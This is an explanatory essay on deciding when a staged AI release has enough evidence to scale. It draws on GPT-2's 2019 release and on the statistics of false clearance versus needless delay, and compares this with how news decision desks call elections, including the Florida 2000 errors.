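# When enough evidence has arrived to declare an AI system safe to scale

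## What is decided when an AI system is released in stages?

In staged deployment, a developer releases an AI system to successively larger groups of people, or with successively wider permissions, and decides before each new stage whether the system may move on. A decision that it may is called clearance. The developer hopes to learn from real use while few people are at risk, because tests before release never quite match what users will do. Whoever grants clearance must judge from limited use what will happen when the system is used much more.

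*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the term "deployment decision protocols" for the rules for deciding whether, how and under what conditions to make a system available. These rules are hard to write for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems), partly because nobody knows the downstream effects well and partly because there are many ways to release a system.

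Here, to "scale" a system means to widen its use. AI researchers more often use the word to mean training a larger model with more computing power, which raises a similar question.

### From the developer's staff to the public

Release usually begins inside the company. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites a definition of internal deployment that covers systems open only to employees and perhaps a few outside experts. Staff use the system for their own work, such as writing code, and report problems. They are unusual users, and they may not have the same version that the public will get. Frontier companies often run "helpful-only" versions in-house, which comply with any request, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026).

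Selected partners may come next, whether outside researchers, security specialists, or business customers who have accepted special terms. The developer can then open the system to a small share of ordinary users, say one in a hundred, and compare their experience with everyone else's, as software companies have long done with routine updates. If the new version has a fault, only those users are affected, and the operator can switch them back. General release follows. Outside users typically reach the system through an interface that logs and meters their use and limits what they can do, so the developer can count sessions as well as complaints. Both counts are needed because ten reports of harm in a thousand sessions is a much higher rate than ten in ten million.

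AI agents, which take actions such as running programs or sending messages, can also be released in stages by widening their permissions while the group of users stays the same. An agent might at first only read files, later change them with a person's approval at each step, and later still work for hours unattended. Each new permission makes new harms possible, so a good record under narrow permissions is only partial evidence of safety under broader ones. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The company saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed, paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

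Staged releases follow no fixed timetable. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that research on a system's social effects generally takes weeks or months and sometimes years. Leaks can also cut stages short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) later, but they leaked after 12 days. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

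A highly capable model can do damage before any outsider has used it, so developers have begun to ask for something like clearance before further training. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour, would stay on hold. It first wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. A month later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run on a frontier model. In November, Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, by at least six weeks, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails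 in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. In a passage reposted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he explained that the company had decided to require better alignment and security than it then had.

### GPT-2 in 2019

An early and well-documented case is GPT-2, a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive writing in bulk. In February 2019, the company announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was withholding the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and releasing a version with 124 million. A version with 355 million followed in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. OpenAI at first gave the three smaller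 sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million. The pauses were meant to leave time to analyze risks and benefits as the models grew, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

In February, OpenAI had no record of public use. It listed abuses it could imagine, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam, and admitted it was not sure its decision was right.

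By May, OpenAI had a little more evidence. It judged the risk of misuse to be higher for the 355-million-parameter model than for the small one, but substantially lower than for the full model, and it believed that many others could already train a similar model. It considered, among other things, evidence of use "in the wild" and experts' inferences about uses that nobody could observe. It also began sharing the two largest versions with partners in AI and security.

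In its August announcement, OpenAI cited research by its partners. In one group of readers, 72% had judged articles by GPT-2 credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, and such results made OpenAI more cautious. It still planned to publish the full model within a few months, but said that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could change the plan. It did not say how much malicious use would be enough to do so.

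When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss the model's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no instance of misuse. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda, so OpenAI knew that harm was possible. It also conceded that it could not be aware of all threats.

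OpenAI's November finding that it had observed no misuse was weak evidence that the larger model was safe to release. People could run the published models on their own machines, where OpenAI kept no log, so it didn't know how many uses there had been or how likely it was to notice misuse. The finding was almost as consistent with misusers keeping quiet as with very little misuse. The public had also used only the smaller versions until then, so months without observed misuse of the 774-million-parameter model were evidence about a weaker system than the one awaiting clearance. OpenAI itself expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable and coherent.

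Others thought the caution was excessive. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers replicated GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, and one announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI's policy. Withholding the original protects few people once a good copy is public. Oren Etzioni, whose Allen Institute for AI had chosen a staged release for a similar model, praised the intent but told MIT Technology Review that he questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

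### False clearance and needless delay

The worry about misuse and the complaint about fanfare concern opposite errors, and defining them requires a tolerance, the highest rate of serious harm at which clearance would be acceptable. False clearance means clearing a system whose true harm rate is above the tolerance, and needless delay means holding back one whose rate is within it. The true rate is the one that would emerge over a very long period of use, so nobody knows it at the time of decision. A developer can therefore commit false clearance even when it has seen no serious harm so far. OpenAI's announcements about GPT-2 gave no tolerance, which is one reason it is still hard to say whether the company waited too long or not long enough.

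In an invented example, a company has built an AI assistant for the public and decided in advance what counts as a serious harm. It will tolerate 1 serious harm in 10,000 sessions, but hopes the actual rate is ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000. At ten million sessions a day, the tolerated rate would mean about 1,000 serious harms daily and the hoped-for rate about 100.

Suppose the makers adopt a simple rule: clear the assistant if its first 10,000 sessions pass without a serious harm, and otherwise hold it back. If the true rate is the hoped-for 1 in 100,000, the chance of a clean run is 0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, or about 90%. A perfectly acceptable assistant would then fail about one time in ten, which is needless delay. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000, twice the tolerance, the chance of a clean run is still about 13.5%, so the rule would produce false clearance roughly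 one time in seven. The makers could ask for 20,000 clean sessions instead. False clearance of the bad assistant would drop to about 2%, while needless delay of the good one would rise to about 18%. With a rule of this kind, the company can make one error rarer only by making the other more common. (The arithmetic treats all sessions as alike and independent, which is generous to early users.)

Statisticians handle the choice by naming a null hypothesis, the claim that a test is designed to reject. Here, the null hypothesis is that the assistant's true harm rate is above 1 in 10,000. The makers may clear the assistant only if the evidence would be improbable were that hypothesis true. False clearance means rejecting the hypothesis when it is true, and needless delay means failing to reject it when it is false.

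One could also start from the opposite claim, that the assistant is within its tolerance, and hold it back only if the evidence overturns that. The choice of starting claim decides what happens when there is hardly any evidence. After 50 uneventful sessions neither claim can be rejected, so the assistant waits under the first arrangement and is released under the second. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to this kind of default in 2025, arguing that a new post on safety tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025).

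A p-value and a confidence bound both express how strongly the data count against a null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of evidence at least as favourable as the evidence in hand if the null hypothesis were true. The null hypothesis here, a harm rate above 1 in 10,000, covers many rates, so one calculates the p-value at 1 in 10,000, where a clean record is most likely. If the assistant has completed 10,000 sessions with no serious harm, the p-value is 0.9999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.37. This is far above the 0.05 that many researchers use as their threshold. The p-value is not the probability that the assistant is unsafe, which also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand. The upper 95% confidence bound is the harm rate at which a record this good would have only a 5% chance, here about 3 in 10,000. Over many uses, bounds calculated this way lie at or above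 the true rate at least 95% of the time. Because 3 in 10,000 is above the tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the makers cannot yet rule out an unacceptable assistant. Both calculations assume that the makers chose to stop at 10,000 sessions before seeing any results.

### The likeness to an election

News organisations face a similar decision on election night. Their analysts "call" a race, declaring a winner before every ballot is counted, once they judge that the remaining ballots cannot change the outcome. Calling a race too early resembles false clearance, and waiting long after the result is beyond doubt resembles needless delay.

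| Election | Staged deployment |
|---|---|
| Votes counted so far | Sessions observed so far (the exposure) |
| Votes outstanding | Uses still to come, and harms that have happened but that the developer has not yet seen |
| The call | The clearance |
| Retraction of the call | Rollback: a return to an earlier version or a narrower stage |

Deciding whether to scale an AI system is like calling an election before all the ballots are counted, because someone has to draw conclusions about the whole from a part that is seldom a random sample. The comparison is imperfect, partly because voters have already cast the outstanding ballots, while most of an assistant's future sessions haven't happened yet. Mistakes are also harder to undo with an AI system. Retracting an election call leaves the ballots unchanged, but rolling back a hosted system only stops it from causing further harm and doesn't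 repair the harm already done. Developers can't roll back a model whose weights are public, as GPT-2's have been since 2019.

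## How is an election called before all the votes are counted?

No national body in the United States collects election results as they come in. Thousands of local offices run the elections, and official certification usually takes weeks, so the Associated Press (AP), a non-profit news agency, compiles the local counts and declares winners. For the midterm elections of November 2026, it planned to post more than 4,000 reporters at county offices and polling places, according to *Explainer-How US news organizations will make midterm race calls* (Singh, 2026). Most television networks and news sites get their vote counts from the AP or a private firm, Decision Desk HQ. Some also use the AP's calls, while others have their own "decision desk", a team of analysts who decide when to call a race.

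### The AP's test

AP analysts declare the leader the winner once they find no circumstance in which the trailing candidate can still catch up, according to WHYY's *AP has declared winners in elections for nearly 180 years*.

Suppose officials have counted 900,000 votes in a two-candidate race, one candidate leads by 40,000, and 100,000 ballots are outstanding. The trailing candidate must win the outstanding ballots by more than 40,000, which requires more than 70% of them. In general, the share needed is one half plus half of the lead divided by the number of outstanding ballots. Whether a candidate could get 70% depends on where the ballots come from. That share would be unremarkable in a city where the candidate's party usually takes 80%, and close to impossible in a county where the party has never passed 55%.

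The AP can call a race before the lead exceeds the number of outstanding ballots, although "any circumstance", read literally, would forbid this because all of those ballots might go to the trailing candidate. It can do so with very little of the vote in, as the title of WFDD's *How a political race can be called with just 2% of precincts* (2026) indicates. (A precinct is the smallest voting district, typically with about 1,000 people.) A statistician would call a decision made with most ballots uncounted a prediction, though one made with very high confidence, because it depends on an estimate of how people marked those ballots. The AP maintains that its calls are not predictions. PBS News Hour Classroom's *Monitoring the midterms* (2026) quotes David Scott, who heads the agency's election services, as saying before the 2026 midterms that "our certainty is our standard".

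Analysts call a race mainly from the vote count, which the AP may update as many as 21,000 times an hour in a general election. They also need the number of ballots still outstanding. Often no official figure exists, so they estimate total turnout and subtract the votes already counted. Decision Desk HQ does the same and refines its turnout estimate during the night. The "percentage of votes counted" on a results page is partly a guess because its denominator is an estimate of total turnout.

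The type of ballot matters because it correlates with party. Since 2020, Democrats have been more likely to vote by mail and Republicans more likely to vote in person on election day. An early Republican lead may therefore shrink if a state counts its election-day votes first, or grow into a comfortable win if it counts mail ballots first. Analysts often know the order beforehand from past elections or officials' plans. They also use past results to estimate how each outstanding area is likely to vote.

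### Surveys at poll closing

Surveys are the only direct evidence of how people voted before officials release any count. In a traditional exit poll, interviewers question people as they leave the polling place, which misses everyone who voted by mail. AP VoteCast, which the AP used in 2024, instead surveyed registered voters wherever they were. In 2025 the polling firm SSRS merged the two methods into one survey, the Voter Poll. According to SSRS, it combines interviews at polling places with phone and text interviews and online panels, and invites some voters by post. The AP and the main television networks used it for the 2026 midterms, and it covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

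Even a survey this large is too imprecise to call a close race. In 2025 the samples had about 4,000 registered voters in each of three states, according to the methods statement from SSRS (2025). A perfectly random sample of 4,000 people who voted would still have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points either way on the lead. The actual samples are not perfectly random, because most people pollsters approach do not answer. In the part of VoteCast that drew registered voters at random in 2024, the response rate was 2.4%, according to AP-NORC's *AP VoteCast* (2025). If people who answer vote differently from those who don't, a larger sample will not correct the resulting bias.

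Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist who works on the CBS News decision desk, says in the Harvard Gazette's *Why it’s become harder to project presidential winner on election night* (2024) that raw exit polls have overstated Democrats by five points since the 1970s, and that nobody really knows why. A Democrat with a raw lead of six points might therefore be ahead by only one, or even behind, given sampling error. Pollsters weight the answers to correct such errors, but the weights depend on who they think will turn out. SSRS reports in *Modeling the 2025 electorate and weighting a multimode voter poll* that its estimates at poll closing in the 2025 elections were more accurate when it based its model of likely voters on the 2017 electorate than on the 2021 electorate.

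A 25-point lead would hold even if all of these errors occurred together. So early on election night, NBC's analysts use exit polls only to see whether they can call uncompetitive races, according to NBC Boston, and they call no race before the last scheduled poll closing in the state. They wait for votes before calling any other race.

### A simulated state with 15 counties

Ansolabehere describes election night as "a missing data problem": analysts see a growing part of something that has already happened and must fill in the rest. Trussler (2023), in *How the Decision Desk Works*, a tutorial that he wrote for NBC's decision desk, shows how to fill it in. He invented a state with 15 counties and two candidates, and let the votes arrive in 18 updates. The Democrat ends with 58.2%. After the first update, only five counties have reported anything:

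| County | Democratic votes | Republican votes | Democratic share | Share at the last election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 158 | 205 | 43.5% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 192 | 3,372 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| 7 | 400 | 1,561 | 20.4% | 19.8% |
| 11 | 954 | 195 | 83.0% | 71.5% |
| 13 | 455 | 281 | 61.8% | 62.2% |

The simplest estimate is the raw average of the votes so far. The Democrat has 2,159 of 7,773 votes, or 27.8%, and seems to be losing badly because county 4, which is overwhelmingly Republican, reported early. That county supplies 46% of the votes in the first update but only about 9% of those in by the twelfth. The raw average does not come near the right answer until the twelfth or thirteenth update.

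Trussler next treats the counties separately. Where a county has reported, he assumes that the rest of its vote will split in the same way. He gives the ten counties with no votes yet the statewide figure of 27.8%. The plain average of the 15 county figures is 32.8%, but this gives small and large counties equal weight, so he weights each county by the number of votes he expects from it. He has to guess that number, and starts with 95% of each county's vote at the last election. The weighted average is only slightly better than the raw one, because two thirds of the state is still assigned the statewide figure, which depends heavily on county 4.

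The large improvement comes from using the results of the last election. Philadelphia votes differently from the rest of Pennsylvania, so a forecast should not assume that its unreported votes will match those of the counties that have reported. The general level of support usually changes between elections, while the differences between counties stay much the same. When Josh Shapiro won the Pennsylvania governorship in 2022, he ran about 7 points ahead of Joe Biden's 2020 result, fairly evenly across the counties. In his shift model, Trussler compares each reporting county with its own past result, averages the changes, and applies that average to the past results of the counties that have not reported.

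In the first update, the five reporting counties are on average 2.4 points more Democratic than at the last election. Trussler's text mistakenly calls them less Democratic, and his code subtracts 2.4 points from the counties that haven't reported when it should add 2.4. County 2, for instance, voted 74.0% Democratic at the last election, so its estimate should be 76.4%, but the code gives 71.5%.

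One can see how much each step contributes by recalculating the first estimate with the votes that each county had reported by the twelfth update as weights. (Nobody would have these weights on the night, but they are close to the true sizes of the counties.)

| What the silent counties receive | Estimate after the first update |
|---|---|
| Nothing (raw average of counted votes) | 27.8% |
| The statewide average so far | about 30% |
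| Their own result at the last election | about 55% |
| Their last result, lowered by 2.4 points as in the code | about 53% |
| Their last result, raised by 2.4 points | about 57% |
| Final result | 58.2% |

Even with the slip, fewer than 8,000 votes now point to the right winner. Most of the gain comes from knowing how the counties that had yet to report voted last time. The shift adds much less here, though it would matter more in a year when opinion had moved a long way. It is also unreliable early in the night, since nearly all of the 2.4-point shift comes from county 11, which moved by almost 12 points based on 1,149 votes. The other four counties hardly moved.

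The remaining weakness is turnout. Analysts can only guess how many votes a county will produce until it finishes counting. By the twelfth update, four counties have finished, with 70%, 68%, 88% and 91% of their previous vote totals. The average is 79%, far below the 95% Trussler had guessed. He now uses the true totals for the finished counties and 79% for the others. He applies this correction only once at least three counties are complete.

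Using the old turnout for every county gave the Republican areas too much weight. The two finished counties with the higher turnout voted more than 80% Democratic, and the two with the lower turnout voted less than 40% Democratic. If turnout had fallen by the same proportion everywhere, the wrong guess would not have affected the estimated shares, because every county's weight would have shrunk equally. A bad turnout guess also distorts the AP's test. With the 95% guess, county 9 would seem to have nearly 12,000 ballots outstanding even though it had finished counting.

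### Strata and types of ballot

Trussler doubts two assumptions that his shift model depends on. One is that the whole state moves together. He notes that in 2020 suburban counties shifted a lot and rural counties did not. The NBC desk therefore divides a state into strata, groups of similar counties, and estimates the shift and turnout within each. It may group counties by how they usually vote or by geography, such as the suburbs of Philadelphia.

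By the twelfth update in the simulated state, the three counties where the Democrats had been weakest had moved by less than one point, while the two where they had been strongest had moved by about 6 and 9 points. A single statewide shift is therefore wrong for both groups. However, each stratum contains fewer reporting counties than the whole state. After the first update, county 11 is the only strongly Democratic county with any votes. Applying its shift to county 6, which had voted 88% Democratic, would give the Democrat slightly more than 100%. Analysts must either wait for more counties or use some data from the rest of the state.

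The other doubtful assumption is that the votes a county has reported resemble the ones it has yet to report. Neighbourhoods may report in an unrepresentative order. If the most Republican precincts of Philadelphia came in first, the city would seem to have moved sharply to the right. Trussler deals with this partly by checking county websites to see which precincts have reported, and partly by waiting. His colleagues are suspicious of any county that seems to have shifted a lot.

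Mail ballots cause a larger version of the same problem. In a hypothetical county, 65% of the 60,000 mail votes and 35% of the 40,000 election-day votes are Democratic, so the final result is 53% Democratic. If officials release the mail votes first and an analyst assumes the rest will be like them, the estimate is 65%, 12 points too high. Many counties do release their ballots in such blocks.

Desks deal with this by treating the two types of ballot as if they came from different counties. In Arizona, NBC's analysts would enter "Maricopa mail" and "Maricopa election day" separately, each with its own past result and its own shift. They can then use Maricopa's mail votes to predict other mail votes, and adjust the election-day estimates only after election-day votes have come in somewhere. Trussler warns that the data on ballot types are full of errors, and that the models built for them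 worked in "maybe 3 states". Mail ballots that officials count late also may not resemble the ones they count early. Fox News assumed they would when it called Arizona in 2020, which Trussler thinks was too early.

Absentee ballots have also made the data coarser, because officials usually report them by county, and the United States has about 180,000 precincts but only about 3,000 counties. Ansolabehere recalls that in 2020 the CBS desk knew when a batch of ballots came from Maricopa County, which holds more than half of Arizona's people, but not which part of the county. Some batches included votes for a particular state legislative seat, which the analysts used to narrow down where the voters lived.

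### How far off the estimate might be

Calling an election requires both an estimate of the result and a measure of its error. The textbook measure is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate from a random sample and the truth. For a share of 27.8% among 7,773 randomly chosen votes, the standard error is about half a percentage point. An analyst who applied the formula to Trussler's first update would be 95% confident that the Democrat would finish with between 26.8% and 28.8% of the vote. The final result was 60 standard errors away from the estimate. The formula accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, but these votes came from whichever counties counted fastest.

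Decision desks measure their model's error by replaying past elections. They take the returns from an election in the order they arrived, run the model at each point in the count, and record how far its estimate was from the final result. Over many elections, this shows how wrong the model tends to be after, say, a third of the vote is in. The method requires no formula for the errors, and it includes errors caused by the order of the count, provided the votes in the current election are counted in a similar order.

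In Trussler's 500 simulated elections, the standard deviation of the errors in the margin falls from about 1.6 points after the first update to 1.0 point about halfway through the night and 0.3 at the second-to-last update. Analysts can use these figures in place of the standard error.

A standard deviation measures how widely a model's errors scatter around their average, so if the model is usually three points too low, analysts have to find and correct that separately. A simulated election follows rules that its author wrote, so the errors spread less than they would in real elections. Replaying real elections avoids this problem, but there are few of them, and voters and counting rules change from one to the next.

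### The Washington Post's model

The statisticians behind the *Washington Post*'s election-night model also worried about changes from one election to the next. *Election modeling in 2024*, a research poster by Cherian, Bronner and Candès, points out that the swings between 2012 and 2016 had a different pattern from those between 2008 and 2012, and that the newspaper's previous model was unstable. The 2024 model therefore estimates the likely size of its errors mainly from counties that have finished counting on election night.

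The model starts with two predictions, the first for counties that have reported nothing. It uses finished counties to estimate how the winning margin and the change in turnout relate to a county's previous margin, racial composition and level of education, then applies those estimates to the counties that haven't reported. This resembles Trussler's shift, except that the expected shift can differ between, for example, counties with many graduates and counties with few. Early in the night, only about 250 counties nationwide may have finished and the data may contain some mistakes, so the statisticians use ridge regression, which keeps the estimated effects small unless the data clearly support large ones.

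For a county that has counted most of its votes, the model extrapolates from the margin so far and corrects for late votes, which often favour one party. Which party they favour depends on each state's rules about when officials may process mail ballots, and the error in the extrapolation is fairly predictable within a state. The model can therefore adjust its estimate for a county that has counted 90% of its vote by using how the margin changed between 90% and 100% in nearby counties.

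For partly counted counties, the model averages the two predictions, giving more weight to whichever has been more accurate. Each prediction's weight is inversely proportional to the square of its typical error. If the prediction from the county's characteristics is typically off by 4 points and the extrapolation by 1 point, the extrapolation gets 16 times the weight. A predicted lead of 10 points and an extrapolated lead of 4 would then average to about 4.4 points.

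The range of uncertainty comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that builds intervals from past prediction errors without assuming that those errors follow a bell curve. Suppose 19 counties have finished counting. The statistician predicts each county's result from the other 18 and records the size of the error, and the second-largest error is 6 points. If a twentieth county is of the same kind and the counties finished in random order, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 20. It has a 2 in 20 chance of being one of the two largest, so an interval of 6 points either side of the prediction will contain the result 90% of the time.

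The *Post*'s version is more elaborate. It lets the size of the misses differ between groups of counties, simulates many possible results for the counties that haven't reported, and adds these up to get a range for each state that should contain the true margin about 90% of the time. It also refits the predictions to many reshuffled versions of the data, to account for the small number of counties they are based on.

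Places do not finish counting in random order. The first to finish are usually small communities with more in-person voting, according to Stanford News' *Stanford statisticians and Washington Post data scientists build more honest prediction models*. For the 2020 version, the modellers had to assume that changes since 2016 in finished areas would also appear in similar areas still counting. When they tested that version on every presidential election from 1992 onwards, its predictions were close to the results. In 2024 they assumed that the errors remaining after fitting were independent from county to county. If 50 equally large counties each miss by about 4 points independently, the misses mostly cancel and the state total is off by about 0.6 points, but if all 50 miss in the same direction for a common reason, the total is off by about 4 points.

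An interval with 90% coverage would also be a poor rule for calling races, since one result in ten would fall outside it. Lenny Bronner, who began the *Post*'s model, said it was meant to warn readers that the votes so far might be unlike the final result, and that it "wasn't about predicting the election". In 2020 the newspaper showed readers the whole range of likely outcomes and left out the average prediction, because people who see an average tend to ignore the uncertainty around it.

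### The decision

NBC's decision desk doesn't project a winner until it is at least 99.5% confident. The AP declared winners in more than 11,000 races in the 2026 primaries alone. A desk that made 11,000 calls at exactly 99.5% confidence would expect to get one in 200 wrong, or 55 in total. Most races are lopsided enough that confidence is far higher by the time anyone calls them.

Under this rule, the lead needed to call a race shrinks as the votes come in, even though the required confidence stays the same. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, 99.5% confidence requires a lead of about 2.6 standard deviations. Based on Trussler's 500 simulated elections, a desk could then call the race after the first update if the estimated margin were above 4.2 points, halfway through the night if it were above 2.5, and at the second-to-last update if it were above 0.9.

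People make the final decision to call a race, not the model. Singh reports that at Decision Desk HQ the whole team must agree, and then the head of data science, Scott Tranter, must sign off. One doubter is enough to stop a call, which reduces the risk of error but can cause delays. The firm has still had to withdraw calls, most recently in a New Jersey primary in 2026. Desks with the same vote count can also make calls at different times. The *New York Times* accepts the AP's call in most contests but reviews competitive ones itself, and may call them before or after the AP.

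When a desk is not ready to call a race, it says why. At NBC, "too early to call" means that the evidence is insufficient, either because the desk has not reached its threshold, though one candidate may be well ahead, or because there is too little data to know the margin. "Too close to call" describes the race itself, and NBC uses it only when it is statistically confident that the final margin will be below 5 points. The AP uses the phrase more narrowly, for a race with no clear winner even after officials have counted everything except late-arriving absentee ballots and provisional ballots (those of voters whose eligibility they still have to check). NBC calls a candidate the "apparent winner" when it has projected that the candidate will win but the victory may depend on a recount or a check of the reported figures.

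On 10 November, a week after the 2026 midterms, the AP had still not called more than a dozen important races, according to I-100's *More than a dozen key races remain too early to call* (2026). Democrats had already won both houses of Congress, so only the size of their majorities was in doubt. In most of the uncalled House races, the candidates were less than one point apart. In Minnesota's 1st District, about 300 votes separated the candidates, with an estimated 99% of votes counted.

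In Mississippi's Senate race, the Democrat Scott Colom led by about 2,600 votes, and the AP could not tell exactly how many ballots were outstanding. The state has no central system for reporting votes, so AP staff were contacting 82 counties one by one. About 2,700 absentee ballots had not come back by the day before, and officials had also been processing some 14,200 provisional ballots. The AP therefore could not rule out that the Republican would catch up.

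Alaska's race for governor was uncalled for a different reason. With an estimated 76% of votes counted, the Democrat led by about 45,000 votes, 49.6% to 28.9%. But Alaska uses ranked-choice voting. If nobody gets more than half of the first choices, officials eliminate the weakest candidates and transfer each of their votes to that voter's next choice. The leader was just short of half, so the outcome could still depend on next choices that officials had not yet counted.

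## Why have early election calls gone wrong?

The best-documented mistakes are two calls that American television networks made about Florida on the night of 7 November 2000. They called the state for Al Gore at about 8 p.m. Eastern and withdrew the call some two hours later. Soon after 2 a.m. they called it for George W. Bush, and by about 4 a.m. they had withdrawn that call too. After a month of recounts and lawsuits, Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of almost 6 million. In 2020, Fox News and the AP called Arizona for Joe Biden days before the other networks. Biden won the state, but so narrowly that people still argue over whether the call was a mistake.

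### Florida at 8 p.m.: the call for Gore

All the networks got their data from Voter News Service (VNS), which ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and the AP owned jointly. VNS interviewed people leaving 45 Florida precincts, collected actual votes from 120 sample precincts, and gathered totals from all 67 counties. Its computers turned these into an estimated lead and a "critical value", a measure of certainty that had to reach 2.6, or about 99.5% confidence. *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) reports that at 7:50 p.m. the model had Gore ahead by 5.4 points, with a critical value of 3.2, and the VNS screen displayed "Call". NBC had already called the state a minute earlier. CBS, Fox, the AP and CNN followed by 7:55 and ABC at 8:02. Officials had counted 237,115 votes, about 4% of the final total.

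The exit poll was badly off. VNS hired the Research Triangle Institute to find out why, and the institute's statistician Paul Biemer testified at a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, published as *Election Night Coverage by the Networks* (2001). He said VNS projected the vote by comparing its sampled precincts with a past election, and had chosen the 1998 race for governor. If it had used the 1996 presidential election instead, he said, the estimate would have been very different and nobody would have called the state for Gore. The sample of 45 precincts was also too small. About half of the voters VNS tried to interview refused or were missed, though Biemer did not think this mattered much in Florida. An internal VNS report, described in CBS News' *More Money Would Have Helped*, found that flaws in the exit-poll model had inflated Gore's lead by as much as 16 points early on.

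To guard against this, VNS analysts could compare a precinct's reported votes with the interviews they had done there and see which way the poll was leaning. By 7:40 p.m. eight sample precincts had reported votes, and the comparison suggested that the poll had understated Gore's support. Warren Mitofsky, who invented the exit poll and was working for CBS and CNN, took this as a reason for confidence. ABC later concluded that the first precincts to report were unlike the rest of the sample. The check had the same weakness as the estimate it was supposed to correct, because it relied on whichever precincts reported first.

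VNS also underestimated the absentee vote. It expected absentee ballots to make up 7.2% of the total, but they made up 12%. It forecast that absentee voters would favour Bush by 22.4 points more than election-day voters did, which was close to the actual 23.7. In a memo a week after the election, VNS's editorial director, Murray Edelman, called the absentee vote the biggest problem in the model. It appears to account for less than half of the error. The model had Gore ahead by 5.4 points in a state that was practically tied. The absentee mistake would have added about 1.2 points to his estimated lead if the 22.4 and 23.7 figures describe the gap between the candidates, or 2.5 if they describe Bush's share of the vote.

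Christopher Achen, a political scientist working for ABC, put the chance of a Gore win nearer 85% than 99% at the time. He had spent four days studying how VNS data had misled every network about a New Hampshire Senate race in 1996. He and a colleague advised ABC to wait, but its competitors had already called the state, and ABC called it too. Biemer's findings support Achen. The uncertainty shown on the VNS screens, and therefore the 99.5% figure, left out several kinds of error, including errors in the absentee estimate and in the choice of past election.

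Gore's lead began to shrink within minutes of the call. At 9:07, an hour after the call, a VNS operator typed an extra digit and gave him 43,023 votes in Duval County instead of 4,302. The error made the projection look sound until VNS corrected it half an hour later. The AP thought it might otherwise have retracted its call sooner.

### Florida at 2 a.m.: the call for Bush

By 2:10 a.m., 97% of precincts had reported, and the analysts had to decide whether Gore could still catch up. VNS's count showed Bush ahead by 51,433 votes with 179,713 left to count, so Gore needed about 64% of them. Mitofsky thought it was an easy call.

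Both numbers were wrong. More than 359,000 votes were still to come, twice the estimate, because turnout was higher than VNS had forecast. Bush's lead was also about 20,000 votes too large because of a faulty memory card in Volusia County. According to Shepard, a precinct with 585 registered voters had reported minus 16,000 votes for Gore. County officials knew by 10:30 p.m. that something was wrong and traced the problem at 1:24 a.m., yet the bad figures entered the VNS system at 2:08. Between 2:05 and 2:10, Bush's lead on VNS screens jumped from 29,386 to 51,433. VNS required a manager to approve any fall of that size in a candidate's total, so someone should have stopped the error.

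The formula for the share a trailing candidate needs shows how much each mistake mattered (minor candidates are left out):

| Figures used | Share of the outstanding vote Gore needed |
|---|---|
| Those on the VNS screens | 64% |
| With the lead reduced by 20,000 | 59% |
| With 359,000 votes outstanding | 57% |
| With both corrections | 54% |

Many of the outstanding votes were in Broward and Palm Beach, two large Democratic counties where 54% was quite plausible. Gore won almost exactly that share.

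The AP did not make this call. Before it joined VNS, it had built its own network of freelancers who phoned in totals from county offices, and its Florida count ran ahead of the VNS count. At 2:16 a.m., when Fox declared Bush the next president, the AP's count showed him leading by 30,513 votes, and the lead was shrinking. Louis Boccardi, the AP's president, told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that his analysts saw a slim chance for Gore even on the VNS figures, because they knew where the remaining ballots were. Newspaper editors on deadline phoned to ask why the AP was holding back, and its executive editor, Jonathan Wolman, wondered whether the mistaken Gore call had made his staff too cautious. Gore had already conceded by 3:11, when the AP told its customers that Bush's lead was down to 6,000 and the outcome was uncertain.

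### Five calls from one source

After Fox's call at 2:16, CBS and NBC called the state at 2:17, CNN at 2:18 and ABC at 2:20. All five desks were looking at the same two wrong numbers, and CBS and CNN shared their analysts. To viewers, five matching calls within four minutes made the result seem very secure. *The Voter News Service and the 2000 Election Night Calls* found that the networks largely failed to say on air that they all depended on VNS, and so gave the impression of independent research.

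Suppose each of five desks has a 1% chance of calling a race wrongly. If their mistakes are unrelated, all five will be wrong together once in ten billion races. If every mistake comes from a shared data feed, all five will be wrong together about once in a hundred races, and the other four calls add no evidence to the first.

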